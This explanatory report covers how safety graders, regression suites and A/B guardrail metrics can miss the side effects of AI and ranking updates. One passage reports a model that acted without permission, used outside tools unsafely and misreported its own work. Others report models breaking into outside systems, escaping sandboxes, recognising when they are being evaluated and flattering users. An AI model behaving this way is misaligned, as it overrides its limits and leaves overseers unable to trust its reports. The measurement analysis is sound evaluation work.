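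These models had regressed badly, since they could no longer answer an ordinary question in sentences, but the safety score misclassified the fault. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model (they used GPT-2), and incoherent replies tend to score high.

Even when replies were coherent, the verdict depended on how the researchers measured safety. They used a second grader to judge whether a reply complied with the request instead of whether it was harmful. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, harmfulness fell between the first and last rounds of training while compliance rose. The verdict also varied by benchmark. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one benchmark and more on another.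 A developer who used only one of them would have concluded that the update made the model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark.

The experiment covered only small models, one fine-tuning method and English, so it does not show how often graders mislead the largest developers. The friendlier chatbot could still cause a milder version of the problem, because a grader trained on curt refusals might misjudge sympathetic ones, and the warmer model would produce many more of those. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts. Those checks need to include replies from the new version, since a grader that was reliable on the old version may not be reliable on the new one.

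### Worn-out tests and new ones

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. A saturated test can no longer show much improvement, but it may be better at detecting a decline than it was before. If only 1% of pass/fail results change between versions, the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 0.3 points, so a one-point drop is about three standard errors and easy to distinguish from noise.

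Saturation is a bigger problem for tests that are supposed to show that a model is not yet dangerous. A model that passes everything might be slightly or far above the test's level. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have become saturated. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

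Developers also add tests to a suite, often for the last thing that went wrong, as OpenAI did with flattery after the trouble with GPT-4o. They can raise the pass marks after a failure too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August once new requirements were in place.

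A test written after a failure protects well against the same failure in the next version but much less against other kinds of failure, and each added test is another chance of a false alarm. Scores on well-known tests can also improve faster than behaviour does. The fall in sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1% may mean that Anthropic has largely solved the problem. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the fall may also be partly due to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

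### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model had fallen short of its safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and that the original account in The Wall Street Journal did not identify them.

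Reportedly, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. But the new model also showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

The improvement and the faults may well be connected, since a model that has learned to push through obstacles could easily treat the need for permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get the balance right. But OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the launch, and said it would investigate.

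Repairing such a regression can have side effects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights to preserve its earlier safety training. On science questions, its safest setting reduced the smallest Llama model's harmful replies from 10.8% to 6.0%, but the model's accuracy fell from 55% to 46%.

The cancelled launch is good evidence that a regression suite can stop a major release at a commercially awkward moment, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. However, it is evidence only about effects that OpenAI was already measuring. The company had tests for deception and for staying within authorised limits, and it had good reason to take them seriously after the summer's incidents. The public accounts also do not give the size of the two falls, so we can infer little about how small a regression the suite could have caught.

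### METR's doubts about a favourable result

A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one, which at least gives developers something to investigate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. The company had previously called it very low. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations.

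Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

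Their last doubt is about the statistical power of the whole safety assessment, rather than of a single test. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for it, as a team can for an A/B test, because a model might misbehave only in situations that none of the tests resemble. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its report, which lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects.

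The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

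## How large or common must an unmeasured effect be before either method notices?

Nobody can calculate the chance that a whole safety assessment misses something, but for a single side effect of known size the sum takes only a few lines. Suppose the update that made the chatbot friendlier also had four side effects, none of which has a metric or test of its own:

- **Worse answers in a rarely used subject.** One conversation in 1,000 is about rare diseases, and in these the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 40%.
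- **Flattery that users enjoy.** The share of conversations in which the chatbot overpraises the user's ideas rises from 5% to 15%.
- **A harmless verbal habit.** In 10% of conversations the new version compares the user's problem to gardening, which the old version never did. Nobody minds.
- **Dangerous advice.** Once in 100,000 conversations the new version recommends something that could seriously injure the user. The old version never did.

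The company's A/B test has a guardrail on thumbs-down ratings, which users normally give in 2% of conversations.

### Dilution in an A/B test

An A/B test compares averages over all the conversations in each group, including the many that a side effect never touched. The average therefore moves by

shift = share of conversations affected × change within them.

Suppose every extra wrong answer about a rare disease earns a thumbs-down, and the thumbs-down rate in conversations about the disease rises by 20 percentage points. If those conversations are only 0.1% of the total, the overall rate rises by 0.02 points, from 2% to 2.02%. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) calls this dilution, because the unaffected users contribute nothing to the effect. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha,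 2024) also multiplies the effect in affected cases by their share of the total, for Amazon experiments that changed the order in which product photos appear.

A common rule of thumb, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) explain in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, gives the number of conversations needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × variance / shift².

This is the sample-size formula from the image-search example, with the shift in place of the margin and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded to 16, for a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is the rate multiplied by one minus the rate, here 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The company therefore needs

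16 × 0.0196 / 0.0002² ≈ 7.8 million conversations in each group.

Even 7.8 million is optimistic, partly because users seldom rate anything. In a nine-week study of a coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only about 2% of conversations. People who ask about a rare disease may also not know that the answer is wrong. If only one in ten of the extra errors received a thumbs-down, the company would need about 780 million conversations in each group. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for this in a real experiment, its planned length grew from one week to four.

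The dangerous advice is even harder to detect. If every instance earned a thumbs-down, the overall rate would rise by about 0.001 points, and the test would need more than 3 billion conversations in each group to detect the change. About 78 people would receive dangerous advice during an experiment large enough to detect the errors about rare diseases. The gardening comparisons don't affect ratings, so this test can't detect them.

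One remedy for dilution is to analyse only the affected cases. In *Measuring Metrics*, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) give the example of a change to the calculator that Bing shows for queries such as "4200 / 75". Few people make such queries, so the team needs to limit the analysis to those who do. Das and colleagues find the affected cases by running both models on a sample of page visits and checking whether they order the photos differently. In a live experiment, this reduced the standard error by 36%, about as much as two and a half times the traffic would.

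The search company could do the same with its new ranking model, which will leave many results pages unchanged. This approach wouldn't help with the chatbot, because the friendlier version words almost every reply differently and nearly every conversation would count as affected.

### When users like the side effect

Flattery can move the metric in the wrong direction, which is worse than dilution hiding an effect. Suppose thumbs-down ratings fall from 2% to 1.5% in the 10% of conversations with extra flattery. The overall rate falls by 0.05 percentage points, which looks like an improvement. More traffic makes the company more confident in this wrong conclusion, because the chance of a statistically significant improvement rises from 14% with 125,000 conversations in each group to 80% with 1.25 million and almost 100% with 5 million.

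Fairly good evidence supports the assumption that users enjoy flattery. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

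In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an ordinary version of one model against versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or heavily flattering. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the heavily flattering version 8.7%. People who discussed politics with the assistants or asked them for help with emails found the objective version less satisfying than the rest. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly differently from the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal.

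Each of the two user studies had only about 50 people per version. By the rule of 16, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so both could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Whether users like the extra flattery or are indifferent to it, a guardrail on thumbs-down ratings won't stop the update, and is more likely to stop a later one that makes the chatbot less flattering.

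### Three conditions for a regression suite

A regression suite doesn't depend on what users like, but it can reveal a side effect only if three conditions hold:

- **Elicitation:** at least one prompt in the suite can bring out the behaviour.
- **Sampling:** the developers collect enough replies for it to appear.
- **Recognition:** the grader can tell that something is wrong.

The number of replies needed depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the developers take random prompts from real conversations, and let p be the probability that a reply shows the behaviour. The chance that n replies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need this to be 5%, so

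n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The developers need 30 prompts to detect the gardening comparisons and 300,000 to detect the dangerous advice.

Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if a complication has not happened in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. A suite of 1,000 random prompts that turns up no dangerous advice therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. That limit is 300 times the rate in the example, at which the suite had a 1% chance of catching any dangerous advice.

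The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of a particular age or sex. Among 300,000 random prompts, only about 300 would concern rare diseases. Even if none of the replies to those 300 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous replies about rare diseases could be as high as 1%.

Some prompts produce a bad reply only occasionally, so asking each one once can miss it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models that had seemed safe on a benchmark gave harmful replies to many more of its prompts when the researchers asked each one thousands of times.

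Seeing a behaviour once after an update doesn't show that the update caused it. If the rate of dangerous advice doubled from one in 200,000 conversations to one in 100,000, developers would need about 4.8 million conversations from each version to detect the change reliably. Measuring the rate precisely takes even more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, requires about 10 million samples.

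*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), gives a real detection limit of this sort. The researchers searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to ChatGPT users for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/p rule, that many replies would probably include at least one example of anything that happens once in 233,000 replies. But the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably find a new type only if it appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, the limit was about one in 35,000 replies. The dangerous advice in the example is about a third as common as that.

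### What the grader misses

If the grader recognises only a fraction g of the bad replies, the number of prompts needed rises to 3/(p × g), so a grader that misses half of them doubles it to 600,000. If the grader recognises none, no suite is large enough, which is the problem with the gardening comparisons. They would appear about 100 times in a suite of 1,000 random prompts, but a grader checking whether the replies were correct and safe would pass every one.

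False alarms matter just as much for rare behaviour. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among 300,000 replies, it would flag about 300 harmless ones along with the three dangerous ones, and someone would have to read them all.

Graders also often miss faults when nobody tells them what to look for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good replies, such as a database command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then had a model revise each reply twice, with and without a simulated user's complaint. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault, they asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the repaired reply 81% of the time when a small model had made the revisions, but only 55% when a large one had.

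For complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less reliable, because an automated judge also decided which replies had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. On the planted faults, where the judge had the correct fix, it agreed well with people. A grader is therefore much more dependable when it has a specific question to answer than when it only has to decide which reply is better, but someone has to think of that question first.

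### Why targeted prompts are so efficient

Suppose the dangerous advice comes up only when people say they have stopped taking a medicine because they feel fine. One conversation in 10,000 is like this, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of them, or one in 100,000 conversations overall. Developers who suspect the problem can write prompts of this kind and need only 3/0.1 = 30 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of 300,000 ordinary conversations. Those 30 prompts would not be expected to reveal dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products.

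Failures often cluster this way. Kim and colleagues generated many variants of simple mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. By learning where the failures were and sampling more from there, the researchers could estimate a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. Developers can use this method without guessing in advance which inputs cause trouble, but they need a way to identify failures, which is easy in mathematics.

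Forecasting could warn a developer about dangerous advice that has not yet appeared in testing, but it is similarly limited, because the developer must already have defined that advice and the test prompts must resemble real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a small set of prompts was to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

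A red team searches more freely, but its findings are a weak guide to how often failures occur. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers deliberately choose prompts that cause failures, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet the same problem. The researchers' own method can use as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies. However, the estimate applies to artificial prompts that the method generates, and the researchers caution against reading it as a rate in real use.

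### Would more metrics and more tests solve the problem?

Because a specific metric or test can make an effect much easier to detect, the company could add thousands of them. This would work well for the errors about rare diseases. Suppose the company sorts conversations by subject and compares thumbs-down ratings within each subject. In the example, the rate for rare diseases rises from 2% to 22%, and about 42 such conversations in each group would be enough to detect the rise. The company would need about 42,000 conversations of all kinds to collect them, instead of 7.8 million.

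It doesn't even need to suspect rare diseases in particular. If it tested 1,000 subjects at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless update would set off about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% among all the subjects would prevent most of these, and would raise the requirement only to about 130,000 conversations in each group. Going from 1,000 tests to 100,000 would add less than half again. (These figures are rough, because the formula is less accurate for small samples. A company that also wanted proof that no subject had got worse would face the much heavier demands of non-inferiority tests.)

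So the statistical drawback of a longer list of checks for harm is smaller than one might expect, at least when the effect is large within its subject. But a longer list can't correct a misleading metric. Sorting the results by subject would still show users enjoying the flattery across subjects, and no change from the gardening comparisons in any of them.

The company would need different metrics, and the ones that change most readily are often poor guides to what is good for users. Dmitriev and Wu compared Bing's metrics with experts' judgments of whether past changes had helped people. Measurements of the system itself, rather than of users' behaviour, responded to many changes but matched the experts' judgments poorly. The number of searches per user tended to fall when the search engine improved, because people no longer had to rephrase their queries. The experts could tell that this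 fall was a good sign because they also looked at user studies and feedback. Someone would have to look at similar evidence for the chatbot before treating fewer thumbs-down ratings as an improvement.

Adding tests to the regression suite would help catch any effect that somebody thinks to test for. A test for flattery needs about 145 prompts, and a program that counts mentions of gardening takes almost no effort. But the chatbot could just as easily have started making comparisons to sailing or cooking, and nobody would write a test for each. A clean result from the existing tests also can't show how many such effects remain. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. Adding prompts to a test is like studying more patients, and doesn't make the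 search more thorough.

The table shows how each method would perform on the four effects, assuming that conversations are independent and graders make no mistakes. Comparisons between versions use a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. In the last column, the figures for the verbal habit and the dangerous advice give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The figures there for rare diseases and flattery assume that each version gets different prompts, and using the same prompts for both would usually require fewer.

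| Side effect | A/B test on thumbs-down ratings | Suite of 1,000 random prompts with no specific test | Suite with a specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers on rare diseases | 7.8 million conversations per group, if every extra error earns a thumbs-down | About one relevant question; the average score falls by 0.02 points | About 85 questions per version |
| Flattery that users enjoy | Looks like an improvement; 1.25 million conversations per group make it significant | About 100 extra flattering replies, which no grader counts | About 145 prompts per version |
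| Harmless verbal habit | Never detected | About 100 replies contain it, but no grader counts them | About 30 prompts |
| Dangerous advice, once in 100,000 conversations | More than 3 billion conversations per group, if every instance earns a thumbs-down | 1% chance of appearing even once | About 30 prompts if developers know what triggers it, otherwise 300,000 |

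## How well have guardrail metrics caught the side effects of ranking launches?

No platform appears to have published the share of harmful ranking changes that its guardrails catch. Airbnb's count of the experiments it stopped, for instance, doesn't include the harmful changes its guardrails missed. The best evidence comes from individual changes whose effects were established in another way, by deliberately making search results worse, running an experiment for months or years, or asking users and publishers.

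### A bug that looked like a success

In a 2012 paper on puzzling experiments at Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Bing show very poor results to the users in one experiment. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the advertisements looked better beside bad results. The bug therefore looked like a success by two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

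To find a metric that points the right way, the paper takes the first goal apart. Bing's query share is its distinct queries in a month divided by those of all search engines. (Consecutive repeats of a query within half an hour count once.) Bing's own total is the product of three terms:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company sets the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether the ranking is good. Queries per session are ambiguous. Someone who makes five queries may be struggling, while someone who stops after one may have found the answer or given up. Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to fall only if users still complete their tasks, but task completion is hard to observe. That leaves sessions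 per user. Satisfied people should come back more often, so a rise is good and a fall is bad, whatever the cause. Bing made this metric a key component of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

Total queries can rise even when the term that matters, sessions per user, falls. If the imaginary search company's new ranking model raises queries per session by 10% and lowers sessions per user by 5%, total queries go up by 4.5%, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045.

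A metric can therefore reveal unforeseen harm only if people agree on whether a rise in it is good or bad. The Bing bug caused huge changes in two metrics, but both moved in the direction executives wanted. Bing's alert for experiments that raise revenue too much would catch a 30% jump, because nobody would believe it, but a milder fault that raised revenue by 1% would be mistaken for an improvement.

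### What return visits can reveal

Researchers have directly tested sessions per user, one of the metrics on which the case for guardrails rests. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment on 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine. For 47 days in early 2011, half of them got an older, worse ranking model. This model changed the top ten results for almost every query, although the top three often stayed the same.

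On the first day, queries per session rose by over 2%, and users less often clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. Sessions per user rose for the first three days, then gradually fell, and the loss became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A one-week test with sessions per user as its only guardrail would have shown no significant harm.

Over the whole experiment, people with the worse ranking were active on only 0.3% fewer days. The effect was again diluted, because many of them saw hardly any bad results. Song and colleagues therefore had human assessors rate the results and picked out about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse. They then followed about 10,000 users from both groups who first made one of these queries after the third week. In the group with the worse ranking, daily sessions soon fell by about 5%, and by as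 much as 20% at the peak. These users also switched to easier searches, such as looking for the home page of a site they already knew.

The guardrail worked, given enough time and users. Sessions per user isn't specific to ranking, so a fault in page layout or spelling correction could lower it too. Nobody had to write test prompts or a grader, as they would for a regression suite, because users supplied the queries by searching as usual, and the drop in how often they came back showed that something was wrong. Random assignment also shows that the change caused the loss, which complaints or a drop in traffic after launch can't show.

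However, the metric is one of the counts for which a longer experiment barely narrows the confidence interval. Kohavi and colleagues found that the interval's width changed by less than 10% over 31 days. A company that wants more precision has to put more users into the experiment each day.

Lasting changes in users' behaviour also cause false alarms. After one 47-day experiment at Bing, the effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. After a bug that gave users a very bad experience, their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. Bing was reusing the same groups of users, so a later experiment could show metric changes that it had not caused. Microsoft responded by reshuffling users for each experiment.

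### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Some side effects develop over months, as users learn what to expect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied one at Google in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). People who keep seeing poor ads become less inclined to click on any ad, which the researchers call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect, called ads sightedness.

Simply running the experiment for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Showing more advertisements changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of that immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations can be larger than the learning itself. The researchers' blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explains how they separated the two with three periods:

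1. In the pre-period, both groups see the old version, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, often about three months, one group sees the new version.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the old version again.

During the post-period, the groups see the same thing. If they still behave differently, the cause must be what the treated users learned.

This design gives no answer until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment, which shows the new version to a fresh random group every day. These people have almost always seen the old version before. On any given day,

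learned effect = click rate of long-exposed users − click rate of newly exposed users,

with both groups seeing the new version. Suppose that the long-exposed users click on 4.8% of advertisements and the newcomers on 5%. Experience of the new version has then made people 4% less willing to click.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that, across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate each time. They also built models to predict this final level from metrics available in a short test. The useful metrics were the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they led to. The team kept the models simple because each long study supplied only one data point. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but changes to the design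 of the page were much harder to model.

Google used these predictions as a long-term OEC. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited. Although Google had one of the world's most developed testing systems, the evidence against the extra ads came from experiments designed for that purpose by a team that already suspected what users might be learning.

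Learning of this kind mattered less in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019), which used a version of Google's daily method with about a million members in each long-exposed group. Members who saw more ads gradually became less willing to click on them, but this effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months, and they were largest among the least active members, whom short experiments tend to miss because many don't visit during the test.

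### How often a longer experiment changes the verdict

Participants in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that a change rarely improves a metric in the short run and worsens it in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment at Microsoft in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. For an ordinary launch, then, a two-week guardrail usually shows at least the correct direction of the long-term effect.

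The exceptions include changes to signals of content quality, which a new ranking model is likely to alter. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these signals, and removing the ones against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages had the greatest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the comparison group's. A guardrail on short-term activity would have missed the harm from Facebook's change and counted against YouTube's useful one.

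Even an effect that never changes direction may be too small to detect at first. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a team would see about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two. Detecting an effect at 15% of its full size takes roughly 45 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

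Companies try to avoid waiting for long-term results by using a surrogate index, a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term metrics. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states the assumption that, among users with the same index value, those who got the new version have the same expected long-term outcome as those who got the old one. Suppose a new ranking model misleads people about rare diseases, and some of them abandon the search engine a year later when they discover the mistake. If their clicks were normal during the test, the index will predict no loss. The index can project a measured effect into the future, but it can't predict an effect that leaves the short-term metrics unchanged.

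A good predictor can also stop working once teams try to raise it. One participant in the workshop described a company that finds a link between activity on day seven and activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone want to stay.

Another mistake is to average only over the users who remain. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, consider a streaming service that puts an advertisement between streams. Users click on it at first, then learn to ignore it, and some leave in annoyance. The researchers therefore multiply the clicks per active user by the share of users still active, and add up the results over time. In 100 simulations, the first week showed a clear gain in clicks and the estimated long-term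 effect per active user was almost zero, but the total value fell. Because the researchers built the departures into the simulation, it shows how the error arises but doesn't measure how common it is.

It is uncertain how often slow harm occurs. Sigerson and colleagues point out that surprising reversals get disproportionate publicity, which makes them seem more common than they are. But companies also end obviously bad experiments early and reserve long ones for their biggest changes, so the available sample isn't representative. The Netflix comparison covers only two months, and Facebook's users still looked more active after one month.

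### Posts that people respond to but don't want

Waiting longer won't reveal a harm that keeps people coming back. The chatbot's flattery was one example, and a similar problem arises on social media when a platform ranks its feed by predicted engagement, such as replies and shares.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed from outside the company in February 2023. They recruited 806 users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the two sets mixed together in random order.

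The tweets the ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Readers were less keen to see the political tweets the ranking picked than the newest ones (0.18). Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

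A general satisfaction survey might not have detected the problem either, because participants slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, across all tweets, political or not. The dissatisfaction was confined to one subject, as with the chatbot's errors about rare diseases.

The audit is limited evidence about launches because it compared ranking with no ranking, instead of an old model with a new one, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which used a separate browser extension, also found that the platform amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

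Replies may be part of the explanation. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. The posts available from accounts they followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for posts the algorithm favoured was −0.15. People liked and shared posts that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study didn't test this explanation causally, and its data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

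Ranking by what people say they want, instead of by engagement, can have side effects too. When Milli and colleagues used this method to rank the tweets they had collected, anger and hostility fell, but largely because the ranking removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports a more optimistic conclusion from an industry workshop, that ranking by engagement increases retention and that adding quality signals and survey answers can increase it further.

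Ranking may also change what people believe, which counts of visits and clicks don't measure. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, according to a passage quoted in a blog post about the study. That is a large off-target effect for a feature meant to increase use, though people will disagree about whether it is harmful.

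Nature Asia reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views or on whom they followed. People had begun to follow conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A company that tests its ranking by removing it for existing users could therefore wrongly conclude that the ranking had never influenced them. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms used this design and found little political effect.

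### Facebook's 2018 change and the people outside the test

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in The Wall Street Journal, used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected, so a post that started an argument could easily outscore one that many people liked.

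Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company was also worried because people were commenting and sharing less. Metz of CNN Business also saw internal charts of that decline.

Tests in August 2018 were favourable. Time on the platform fell, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. The result for daily users matters most here, because people's return to a service is the kind of broad outcome that Kohavi and colleagues recommend measuring. That result was favourable and had a clear meaning, even though other evidence was unfavourable.

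Evidence of the side effects of Facebook's new ranking formula came from surveys, complaints and analysis of posts. During the summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly asked users about their feeds, and many said that the quality had fallen. In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to complain that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. The data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted from half negative posts to 80% negative because of the change.

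This is weaker evidence of cause than an A/B test would provide. The party was estimating its own behaviour, with no comparison group, and BuzzFeed had a motive to complain because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The company's researchers had raised a much narrower concern, that publishers and parties were changing what they posted, and the accounts from several countries agree on that point.

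This is the kind of response that A/B tests measure badly, as Hron and colleagues argued. Let Y(ranking, posts) be the average experience of users, given a ranking model and the posts available to it. A test before launch measures

Y(new, old posts) − Y(old, old posts),

whereas the effect of the launch, once publishers have adapted, is

Y(new, new posts) − Y(old, old posts).

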